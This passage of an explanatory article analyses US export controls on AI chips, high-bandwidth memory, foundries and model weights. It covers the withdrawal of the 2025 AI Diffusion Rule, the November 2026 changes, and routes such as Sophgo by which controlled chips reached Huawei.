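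The license requirement applies to exports to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A headquarters test extends it to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A sale to a Malaysian-owned buyer in Malaysia would not need a license under this entry. BIS presumes approval of applications to sell to buyers in China whose headquarters and ultimate parent are elsewhere, such as an American company's packaging plant, and presumes denial of other applications.

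Congress's caution about acting alone applies less to HBM than to most products, because BIS could apply its controls to all three established manufacturers. The main alternative was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker that was only beginning to produce HBM.

### The exception for older memory

Some products with little bearing on AI, such as certain networking chips, also use HBM, and their designers may want to package them in China. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows this for memory with a density below 3.3. Standard HBM2 qualifies, with a density of 2.8. A faster version of HBM2, which runs at 307 gigabytes per second, does not qualify because its density is just over 3.3. The HBM2E that Huawei uses does not qualify either.

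The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country in Country Group A:5, and must not have an ultimate parent in China. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Neither distributors nor sites in China that also produce advanced chips may receive it.

What happens next depends on who owns the packaging site:

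- A site with its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer.
- Any other site must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them before passing them on.

If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop dealing with that designer or site until it has explained the difference. If it cannot explain the difference, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. On a shipment of 100,000 stacks, up to 1,000 could go missing without triggering this procedure. That would be enough for 125 processors with eight stacks each, although the memory would be slower than Huawei's current chips need.

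The finished chip must also stay below the processor thresholds in 3A090. Companies from friendly countries can package faster products under a separate temporary license that BIS set to expire on December 31, 2026. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year.

### Memory already attached to a processor

3A090.c does not cover memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor if processing is the main function of the finished chip. The exporter classifies that chip by its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Memory attached only to a logic chip that controls and connects it is still covered by 3A090.c.

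BIS reasoned that the rules for the finished product were enough to control the memory inside it, but they were not enough for the H20, which fell outside 3A090 and could go to China without a license until April 2025. Each H20 carried six stacks of HBM3, so every 100,000 chips brought in 600,000 stacks that SK Hynix or Samsung could not have sold to Huawei separately.

The gap mattered mainly to companies that wanted to run AI models. Huawei could not easily use the memory in an H20, because a stack is difficult to remove without damage. But in April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a Taiwanese design company had arranged for Samsung HBM2E to be packaged with cheap logic dies, deliberately using solder weak enough for buyers in China to detach the stacks. Such a product would fit the exclusion poorly, since processing would hardly be its main function, but a customs officer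 would have trouble telling this from the sealed package.

The H200 sales that BIS approved from December 2025 raised the same issue on a larger scale. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. Few of the 879,868 chips approved for Chinese companies arrived, but if all of them had, with at least six stacks each, they would have brought more than five million stacks to China. Allowing memory into China on finished chips is consistent with BIS's stated purpose for 3A090.c, which was to slow China's production of its own AI chips. The control does much less to limit the total amount of fast memory that Chinese companies can use.

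### Stockpiles and Chinese production

The December 2024 rule took effect on December 2, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with the HBM control. Reuters had reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies, including Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups, were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of US restrictions. One of its sources said that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

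SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks from Samsung before the control, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. The estimate is uncertain because neither company published such figures, but even half that number would have kept Huawei supplied for a long time. The control was announced after months of press reports, and it could limit production only once Huawei had used up the stock.

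CXMT then largely determined how tight the limit became. Trade publications reported in 2024 that it had begun producing HBM2, and in 2025 that it aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. SK Hynix had started mass production of HBM3 in 2022, so CXMT would have been about four years behind even if it met that goal. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make around two million stacks in 2026, less than a sixth of the estimated stockpile and enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

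Huawei was more optimistic. Also in September 2025, it announced two types of HBM of its own for its 2026 processors. The faster type would give a processor 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, as much as an H20. Huawei did not announce how many working stacks it could make, which matters more than speed for China's total output.

### The dies that reached Huawei

Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, stopped supplying it in September 2020. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC.

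TSMC had made such dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, the chips Sophgo ordered were Huawei's Ascend 910B. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, later called Sophgo a front company that had enabled Huawei to obtain "millions" of dies. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

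The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put the number of dies at more than two million in March 2025, citing government officials. SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 1 million to 1.45 million processors, fewer than the 1.6 million that the estimated memory stockpile could supply. If these estimates are roughly right, Huawei had prepared for a shortage of both dies and memory.

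TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 13 other companies in China to the Entity List, along with two in Singapore. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### Why a foundry may not know what it is making

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Before 2025, a foundry needed a license to make a Chinese customer's AI chip only if the chip exceeded the 3A090 thresholds, and it depended heavily on the customer to say whether the chip did. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat the combination of HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign that a chip very likely needed a license. (Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic.) But BIS later concluded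 that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds, so a dishonest customer could avoid the warning sign by staying below 50 billion.

Foundries could not easily check a chip's performance themselves, because it is hard to work out from the design file and some contracts forbid them to analyze that file at all. A customer could also order dies that each fall safely below a limit, then pay a packaging company to join several of them into one much more powerful processor. The foundry could not detect this from its records or from the individual dies.

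BIS therefore wanted measures that someone other than the customer could verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can work with the packaging company to determine how many transistors the finished chip contains.

### The presumption and the ways around it

The foundry rule of January 16, 2025 applies to logic chips, which process data rather than store it. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it covers those made with a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with transistors that are not flat. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, BIS presumes it is a data center AI chip in 3A090.a, the strictest category. The exporter must either show that the chip is something else or get a license.

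This shifts the burden of proof. A foundry that believed Sophgo's description of its chip might previously have concluded that it needed no license. Under the presumption, a customer's assurance is no longer enough. The original rule gave exporters three ways to overcome it:

- **The designer:** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company counts as "authorized" because it meets other conditions.
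- **The foundry:** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **The packaging company:** A company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

The approved designers included large companies such as Nvidia and AMD. Smaller designers without approval mostly used the other two routes (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, were Korean.

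The exporter estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the process's transistor density by the area of each die, then adding up all the dies in the package. A 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die reaches the limit of 30 billion at about 330 square millimeters. Two dies of 200 square millimeters would each pass separately with 18 billion, but a package containing both would fail with 36 billion. At 16 nanometers, with roughly 30 million transistors per square millimeter, a die would need about 1,000 square millimeters to reach the limit, which is more than standard chipmaking machines can print in one piece. Most single-die chips made with that process therefore pass easily.

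A chip's transistor count is easier to verify than its performance, but it is a cruder measure. A large chip for a car or a network switch can have more than 30 billion transistors and do little AI arithmetic, while a small AI accelerator can stay below the limit. For chips without HBM, BIS set the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, which gives ordinary products room to add transistors.

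### The gap after May 2025

After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear how much of the foundry rule remained in effect. Tom's Hardware describes the foundry rule as suspended, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes only the AI Diffusion Rule as unenforced.

The two rules depended on each other. The foundry rule's presumption that a die belonged in 3A090.a mattered only if a 3A090.a chip needed a license for its destination, and BIS had relied on the Diffusion Rule to require one everywhere. Without that rule, a foundry in Taiwan could argue that it was free to ship a die to an unapproved designer in Malaysia, even if the presumption still applied. Moolenaar raised this problem in August 2026, writing that the May announcement had left unclear whether companies like TSMC could send unpackaged dies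 to such designers outside China without the required checks.

In June, a Democratic and a Republican senator had already asked for tighter rules to stop contract manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had just clarified that selling finished chips to those subsidiaries required a license. The clarification would have done little if a subsidiary could order chips of its own design from a foundry and describe them as less powerful than they were.

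### What changed in November 2026

The rule of November 19, 2026 restricted who can use the two routes based on transistor count. 이 reports that designers can no longer use them if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, one of the countries of concern in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia. Designers in Singapore, Malaysia and the three other countries for which BIS added a license requirement in the same rule cannot use them either. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorized.

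A small company in Singapore might design a chip with 25 billion transistors, have a foundry in Taiwan make the die, and have an approved company in South Korea package it and confirm the transistor count. Under the 2025 rule, that confirmation was enough to show that the chip was not a controlled AI chip. BIS now presumes that the chip is controlled regardless of its transistor count, and the exporter needs a license to send it to Singapore unless the designer has the right status.

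The change is aimed at Chinese-backed companies that set up in Southeast Asia and divide an AI chip into parts small enough to avoid the controls. BIS said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies seeking to use advanced chip factories in third countries. It also affects honest designers in Singapore or Malaysia whose chips are unrelated to AI, who must seek approval from a foreign government or wait for a license. Some in South Korea are reportedly concerned that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business.

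A buyer could also set up in a country that is not on the list and hide its parent company. A designer in Ireland, for example, could still use the transistor routes unless the foundry discovers that its owners are in China. A 3A090.a chip going to Ireland also does not need a license for its destination, because BIS formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement in the same rule. The control therefore still depends on the foundry knowing who owns such a buyer, the weakness that Sophgo exposed.

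### Using a Huawei chip

BIS has also tried to restrict what happens to Huawei's chips after they are made. On May 13, 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published guidance on advanced Chinese AI chips, naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

The legal argument has three steps. First, the chips are probably subject to the EAR, because they were designed or made with American software or equipment. Second, whoever produced them for Huawei or transferred them to it probably needed a license and did not have one. Third, General Prohibition Ten forbids buying, selling, transporting, servicing or using an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that it was involved in a violation. By publishing its view that these chips probably were involved in a violation, BIS made it harder for a buyer to claim not to have known. BIS said it did not intend to pursue companies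 that obtained a chip only to test or analyze it.

Under General Prohibition Ten, a company could break US law by running a Chinese chip in its own data center, even if it exports nothing. This is an unusually broad use of export controls. BIS first said in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but it soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. The revised wording fits the legal argument better, because whether the prohibition applies depends on what the user knows and how that particular chip was made.

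BIS has few ways to enforce the guidance inside China, where most Ascend chips are. The guidance matters more to companies elsewhere that need American technology and could lose access to it. A week after it appeared, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, and the ministry withdrew the statement within a day. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the guidance by warning that anyone who helped carry it out could be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them because of the guidance.

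## The 2025 plan to license AI chips worldwide and how it was withdrawn

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced American AI chips to any country. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS abandoned it on May 13, when it also published its guidance on Huawei's chips.

Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips away from China. With this rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to decide where anyone could gather enough chips to train a leading AI model. It reasoned that such models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that every export, even to an ally, added some risk of theft or diversion.

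### A license for every country

The worldwide requirement applied to chips in 3A090.a and to computers containing them. BIS then created so many exceptions that most sales would not have needed an individual license. A seller would have gone through these steps:

1. If the buyer was in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or had its headquarters or ultimate parent there, BIS would presumptively deny a license, as before.
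2. If the buyer was located and headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies, the seller could ship without a license once the buyer had signed a certification.
3. If the buyer was anywhere else and wanted only a small number of chips, the seller could ship without a license and notify BIS.
4. If BIS had approved the buyer in advance as a validated end user, the seller could ship up to that company's own limit.
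5. Otherwise the seller had to apply for a license, which BIS would presumptively grant until the country had used up its quota and refuse after that.

The 18 allies were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. BIS said that their governments had measures against diversion and that companies there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A buyer had to meet both the location and headquarters conditions, so a Polish company's data center in Germany would have needed a license, though BIS would normally have granted it.

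The plan largely exempted gaming cards. An existing license exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers, and BIS extended it to every country outside the arms-embargoed group, so a shop in Warsaw could still have imported an RTX 4090 freely.

### Quotas in processing performance

BIS set its quotas in TPP, added up over all the chips in question. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota for a country converts as follows:

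790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

Dividing the small-buyer limit of 26,900,000 TPP in the same way gives about 1,700 H100s. Nearly all the limits in the rule equal round numbers of H100s, which suggests that officials chose the number of chips first and then converted it to TPP.

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer, per calendar year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
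| Country quota, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| Country quota after security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| Validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
| Validated company in one country, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | about 270,000 |
| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

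Because quotas were counted in TPP, newer chips used them up faster. A country could have imported 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each. Weaker chips that fell outside 3A090, such as the H20, didn't count, so a country could have imported any number of them. The H20 is nonetheless better than the H100 at some kinds of work.

The country quota covered the chips installed over the whole period, and chips that failed or left the country no longer counted toward it. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licenses were generally valid for one year, which made it harder to reserve part of a quota without buying anything. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips.

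BIS intended the quotas to let buyers develop any model except the most advanced. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly two months, which was about enough to train a leading model at the time. A country that put its whole quota into one data center could therefore have trained such a model. BIS evidently expected the leading developers to be well beyond that level by 2027.

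The small-buyer limit was much safer in this respect, because 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to do the same job. But the limit applied to each buyer separately, so ten shell companies with hidden owners could have obtained 17,000 chips between them in one year and another 17,000 the following January. BIS excluded distributors from this exception and required each buyer to certify that it had not exceeded the limit through purchases from other sellers. The seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the shipment, but had no independent way to check it.

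### Approving a data center in advance

Since 2007, BIS had run a validated end user program that let trusted companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. In September 2024, it opened the program to data centers in countries where AI chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies in many more countries a reason to apply, because it required licenses worldwide and set quotas, and it also split the authorization in two.

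A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a universal validated end user. One approval would then cover data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, subject to limits on where the company put its chips:

- It could keep no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could keep no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.
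- If it was American, it had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have gone outside the allied countries, but no more than 70,000 to any one country, such as Malaysia, so the company would have needed at least four such countries to reach 250,000. Because the limits were percentages, they favored the largest companies. A competitor with 100,000 chips could have placed only 7,000 in Malaysia.

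The other version, the national validated end user, was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Each approved company would have its own limit for each country, and that limit would rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS set the limits to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

The company limits were separate from the country quotas. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose chips count against its host country's quota only until it becomes a validated end user. Two validated companies in India could therefore have held 640,000 H100 equivalents there by 2027, on top of the 50,000 available to everyone else. The quotas limited only companies without validated end user status, although Gayed's investment newsletter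 *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) describes them as "hard national compute caps".

To become a validated end user, a company had to show how it ran its data centers and meet BIS requirements for ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. It had to protect the chips and data to the standard of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Applicants also had to disclose their dealings with governments and militaries in the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Universal validated end users had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site.

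BIS recognized that one firm may own the chips in a data center while others own the building, guard it, manage the network or use the computing power. The owner of the chips had to apply for approval, and any other company operating them needed approval too. Under the 2023 rule, BIS had mainly considered where a buyer and its parent company's headquarters were located. A Malaysian operator could do little about either, but it could hire better guards and choose different suppliers to meet the 2025 plan's requirements.

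The rule also required buyers in the allied countries to certify that, without permission from BIS, they would not give companies based elsewhere enough computing power to train a model covered by the new control on model weights (ECCN 4E091). A German cloud company could have rented a few hundred H100s to a Brazilian start-up, but would have needed permission to rent it 50,000 for several months. The boundary was unclear because even a small cluster can train a large model if it runs for enough years. BIS placed no new restrictions on customers who only used a finished model through an app or a programming interface.

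With this certification, BIS could influence cloud services without claiming that renting out a chip was an export, because the buyer accepted the limit on its customers as a condition of receiving the chip. BIS therefore had much more influence over companies that wanted to keep buying chips than over those that already had all they needed.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS's main practical argument was that country-by-country controls were too easy to evade. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was normally required. The 2023 headquarters test already covered those sales, but only if the seller knew who owned the buyer. Under a worldwide requirement, BIS would at least see a large order from an unfamiliar company in an unlisted country before the chips shipped.

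It also argued that gradual exports would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the largest clusters spread, and that companies would accept strict security rules in return for more chips. Fixing the quotas through 2027 was supposed to make the policy predictable.

On the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, argued that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The rule's exception for gaming cards addresses much of the complaint about gaming computers. The complaint about secrecy is fairer, because BIS had not published a proposal for comment, although it did allow 120 days for comments before companies had to comply.

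The cloud companies were more divided. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, warned that the rule would hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar argument in February 2025, but wanted to remove the quotas and keep the security standards. Microsoft had a commercial reason to prefer that compromise, because it could meet the standards more easily than most of its smaller competitors.

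Their warning about Chinese competition was premature at best. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if Huawei had exported all of them and each had matched an H100, they would have filled the default quotas of only four countries. The warning is stronger over a longer period, because a government that expects to run out of American chips in 2027 has a reason to start working with Huawei earlier.

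Countries outside the group of 18 objected to their ranking as well as to their chip quotas. Only ten of the 27 members of the European Union were on the list. The European Commission expressed concern about the restrictions on the others and argued that selling chips to the whole bloc was in America's own interest. The division was also hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely between Germany, which was on the list, and Poland, which was not. The rule allowed for doubling a quota and set larger limits for validated companies, but neither provision explained why Poland was treated as riskier than Spain. Six weeks earlier, BIS had treated Poland and India as friendly countries in its exception for older high-bandwidth memory.

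The quotas are harder to defend than the security duties. If a data center in Warsaw is as well guarded as one in Madrid, a quota restricts it without making its chips safer. BIS had a reason to care about quantity, because chips in a friendly country could still come under the control of a less friendly government. But that reason applies mainly to clusters large enough to train leading models, and much less to a country whose 50,000 chips are spread over dozens of ordinary businesses.

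### Withdrawn by press release

The Trump administration sided with the critics. BIS first called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts. When BIS rescinded the rule, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The same week, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Under the rule, the country's default quota would have been 50,000 over three years.

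BIS announced on May 13 that it would publish a formal rescission, tell its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime, and issue a replacement later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The formal rescission took 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

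Until then the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Its main compliance date passed on May 15, 2025, two days after the press release. From that day, a company that shipped a large order of H100s to Poland without a license was technically violating the rule, although BIS had said it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury writes that companies had to decide for themselves, based on risk, whether to comply. A company that relied on the press release would have had a good defense if BIS had changed its mind, but few exporters want to take that risk.

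Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. If it did, the Congressional Review Act required the agency to submit it to Congress before it took effect, and Congress could then use a special procedure to reject it.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats the decision not to enforce, announced in the press release, as a rule because it was already final and applied to everyone. The press release also announced the planned rescission, which GAO did not treat as a rule because it was only the start of a process.

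The Commerce Department argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO distinguished this case from the Education Department's temporary relief for student loan borrowers, under which payments remained due, interest continued to accrue, and only the penalties were postponed. BIS, by contrast, was acting as if the obligations no longer existed. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal matter.

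GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, nearly a year after the press release. The decision had little practical effect because GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation, and a resolution rejecting the policy would have needed either the signature of the President whose administration had adopted it or enough votes to override a veto.

### Chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

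The press release also made it unclear whether a control that the new administration had wanted to keep still applied. From November 2023, a seller clearly needed a license to ship H100s to a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent, because the headquarters test applied in every country. In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement for 3A090.a chips to another part of the regulations and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A seller could therefore argue that BIS had removed the old requirement and suspended the new one, and that nothing prevented the sale.

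The problem was confined to countries that had no country-wide license requirement before 2025, such as Malaysia and Germany. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, an older requirement of this kind still covered the sale. BIS had also left the requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips unchanged, so the regulations were clearer about a Chinese subsidiary's purchase of a weaker data center chip than about its purchase of an H100.

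On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still needed a license. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that non-enforcement had covered only the obligations that rule had added.

This is probably the best reading of what BIS intended. Nobody in the administration had proposed letting Alibaba buy H100s freely through a German subsidiary, and BIS issued the press release alongside measures that it presented as tougher on China. But sellers had some reason to be confused. The requirement for these chips remained only in a regulation that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce. Less than three weeks before the guidance, GAO had described that promise as a "blanket non-enforcement policy".

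BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the regulations to stop using or servicing chips already in place. A Chinese subsidiary that had received H100s during the year of uncertainty could expect to keep running them for the time being, but it needed a license for its next order. This leniency avoided sudden shutdowns for operators that had acted in good faith, but it also let some Chinese companies keep benefiting from BIS's unclear drafting. BIS also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

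### What BIS kept in November 2026

BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. It removed the worldwide license requirement, along with the country quotas and the control on model weights. It also removed the exceptions for allied countries and small buyers, since sellers no longer needed them. The table compares what a seller would have needed to ship a large order of H100s under each set of rules, assuming the buyer did not plan to rent computing power to Chinese companies.

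| Buyer | 2023 rule | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No license | Certification | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | No license | License within quota, or validated status | No license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No license | License within quota, or validated status | License |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | License | License within quota, or validated status | License |
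| Alibaba subsidiary in Germany | License, usually refused | License, usually refused | License, usually refused |

Malaysia's position changed because BIS added license requirements for five countries in the same rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier requirement for Saudi Arabia and most of the other countries it had added in 2023.

One of the two provisions BIS kept from the AI Diffusion Rule is a license exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips. It lets a private manufacturer outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled chips for that work without a license. The manufacturer cannot use the chips to train AI models, its products must be for customers outside those places, and it cannot have its headquarters or ultimate parent in any of them. Without this exception, the new requirement for Malaysia could have disrupted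 the many factories there that package and test chips for export.

The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, so an H100 in Poland stays under US jurisdiction even if it arrived without a license. BIS can therefore add countries or conditions more easily later, because it does not first have to establish authority over the chips.

It is less clear whether the simpler validated end user program of 2024 survived. Gayed refers in one place to the removal of the program's "cap structure" and in another to the removal of the whole data center framework. In either case, the 2025 placement limits no longer apply. An American cloud company may now keep more than half of its AI chips abroad, and a data center in Poland can buy 100,000 H100s without meeting any US security standard.

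## The export control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. Until January 2025, BIS had tried to keep China from training advanced models by restricting chips and memory. But someone who gets a copy of a trained model's weights doesn't need to train it.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive. One server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and run it for a few users. The developer may have needed tens of thousands of chips for several months to train it.

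The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the weights are also the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), and competitors can work out much of the rest. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove such safeguards more easily. A leak would be very hard to reverse because everyone who received the file could copy it.

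### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS put the control in a new entry, ECCN 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. It covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, meaning every value the model had learned in training. Developers had to count the initial training and all later rounds, but not the work of collecting and selecting the data. BIS illustrated the count with a simple network, which gives a formula that developers also use as an estimate for large models:

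training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each training token, the computer does two operations per weight to produce an output (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 500 billion weights on about 33 trillion tokens would therefore take 10²⁶ operations. BIS set the threshold at that level because copies of smaller models were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models.

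Published weights were outside the control, however much training had gone into them. US export rules generally do not apply to published information, and BIS also thought that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It mentioned small companies that had built translation tools on them and independent researchers who studied their safety. If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new weights also stayed outside 4E091 unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. (BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanation of the rule, but the regulation itself has the larger number.)

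BIS also wanted to exempt closed models that were weaker than the best open model, since nobody would need to steal them. A closed model qualified if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Developers could rely on official guidance about the current threshold or ask BIS to classify their model.

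A further provision covered models trained on the output of other models. Without it, a developer could have trained a strong closed model just below the threshold and used its output to train a second one. If more than a tenth of the training relied on unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data toward the threshold. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

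These invented examples show how the provisions would have worked together:

| How the developer made the model | Operations needed to match the best published model | Under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ operations, weights kept private | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, weights kept private | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, weights kept private | 3 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, weights published | Any number | No |
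| 4 × 10²⁵ operations added privately to a published model of 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 8 × 10²⁵ operations added privately to a published model of 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on answers from a private model of 9 × 10²⁵; weights kept private | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

### Who could have received the weights

The license requirement applied to every country, but a company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could have received controlled weights without a license anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if it stored them in a facility that met certain BIS security standards. Companies headquartered elsewhere would have needed a license, which BIS would presumptively have denied. For example, an American cloud company could have kept a controlled model in a secure data center in India without a license, but an Indian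 company would probably have been denied a license to keep it there.

This was much stricter than the policy on chips. A Polish company could have bought thousands of H100s within its country's quota, but it would probably not have received a copy of a controlled model. BIS justified the difference by pointing out that a diverted model file, unlike a chip, could be copied and spread worldwide.

US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS waived the license requirement for deemed exports to regular, permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, so an Indian engineer at an American AI company could have kept working with its weights.

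The control did little to prevent theft inside the United States, because thieves would ignore the license requirement and BIS applied its security standards only to weights that a company sent abroad.

### Weights produced abroad on American chips

BIS used another foreign direct product rule to control weights produced outside the United States, such as those of a model trained in France by a French company. The rule treated a data center as a factory and the AI chips in it as the factory's main equipment. If the chips were subject to US rules and advanced enough for the chip controls, any 4E091 weights produced on them were also subject to US rules. The French company would then have needed a license to give its closed model to a customer headquartered in India.

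The company could not have avoided the rule by finishing the training on other hardware. BIS specified that weights stayed under the rule after fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose) or quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory). Even a model trained entirely on Huawei chips might have been covered, because BIS later took the view that those chips were probably subject to US rules too.

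But the rule would have had little effect on a Chinese company that trained a model in China and used it there, because the company would not have exported the weights or transferred them to anyone. It also would have needed no license to publish them, as Chinese developers often did.

### Cloud providers and red flag 28

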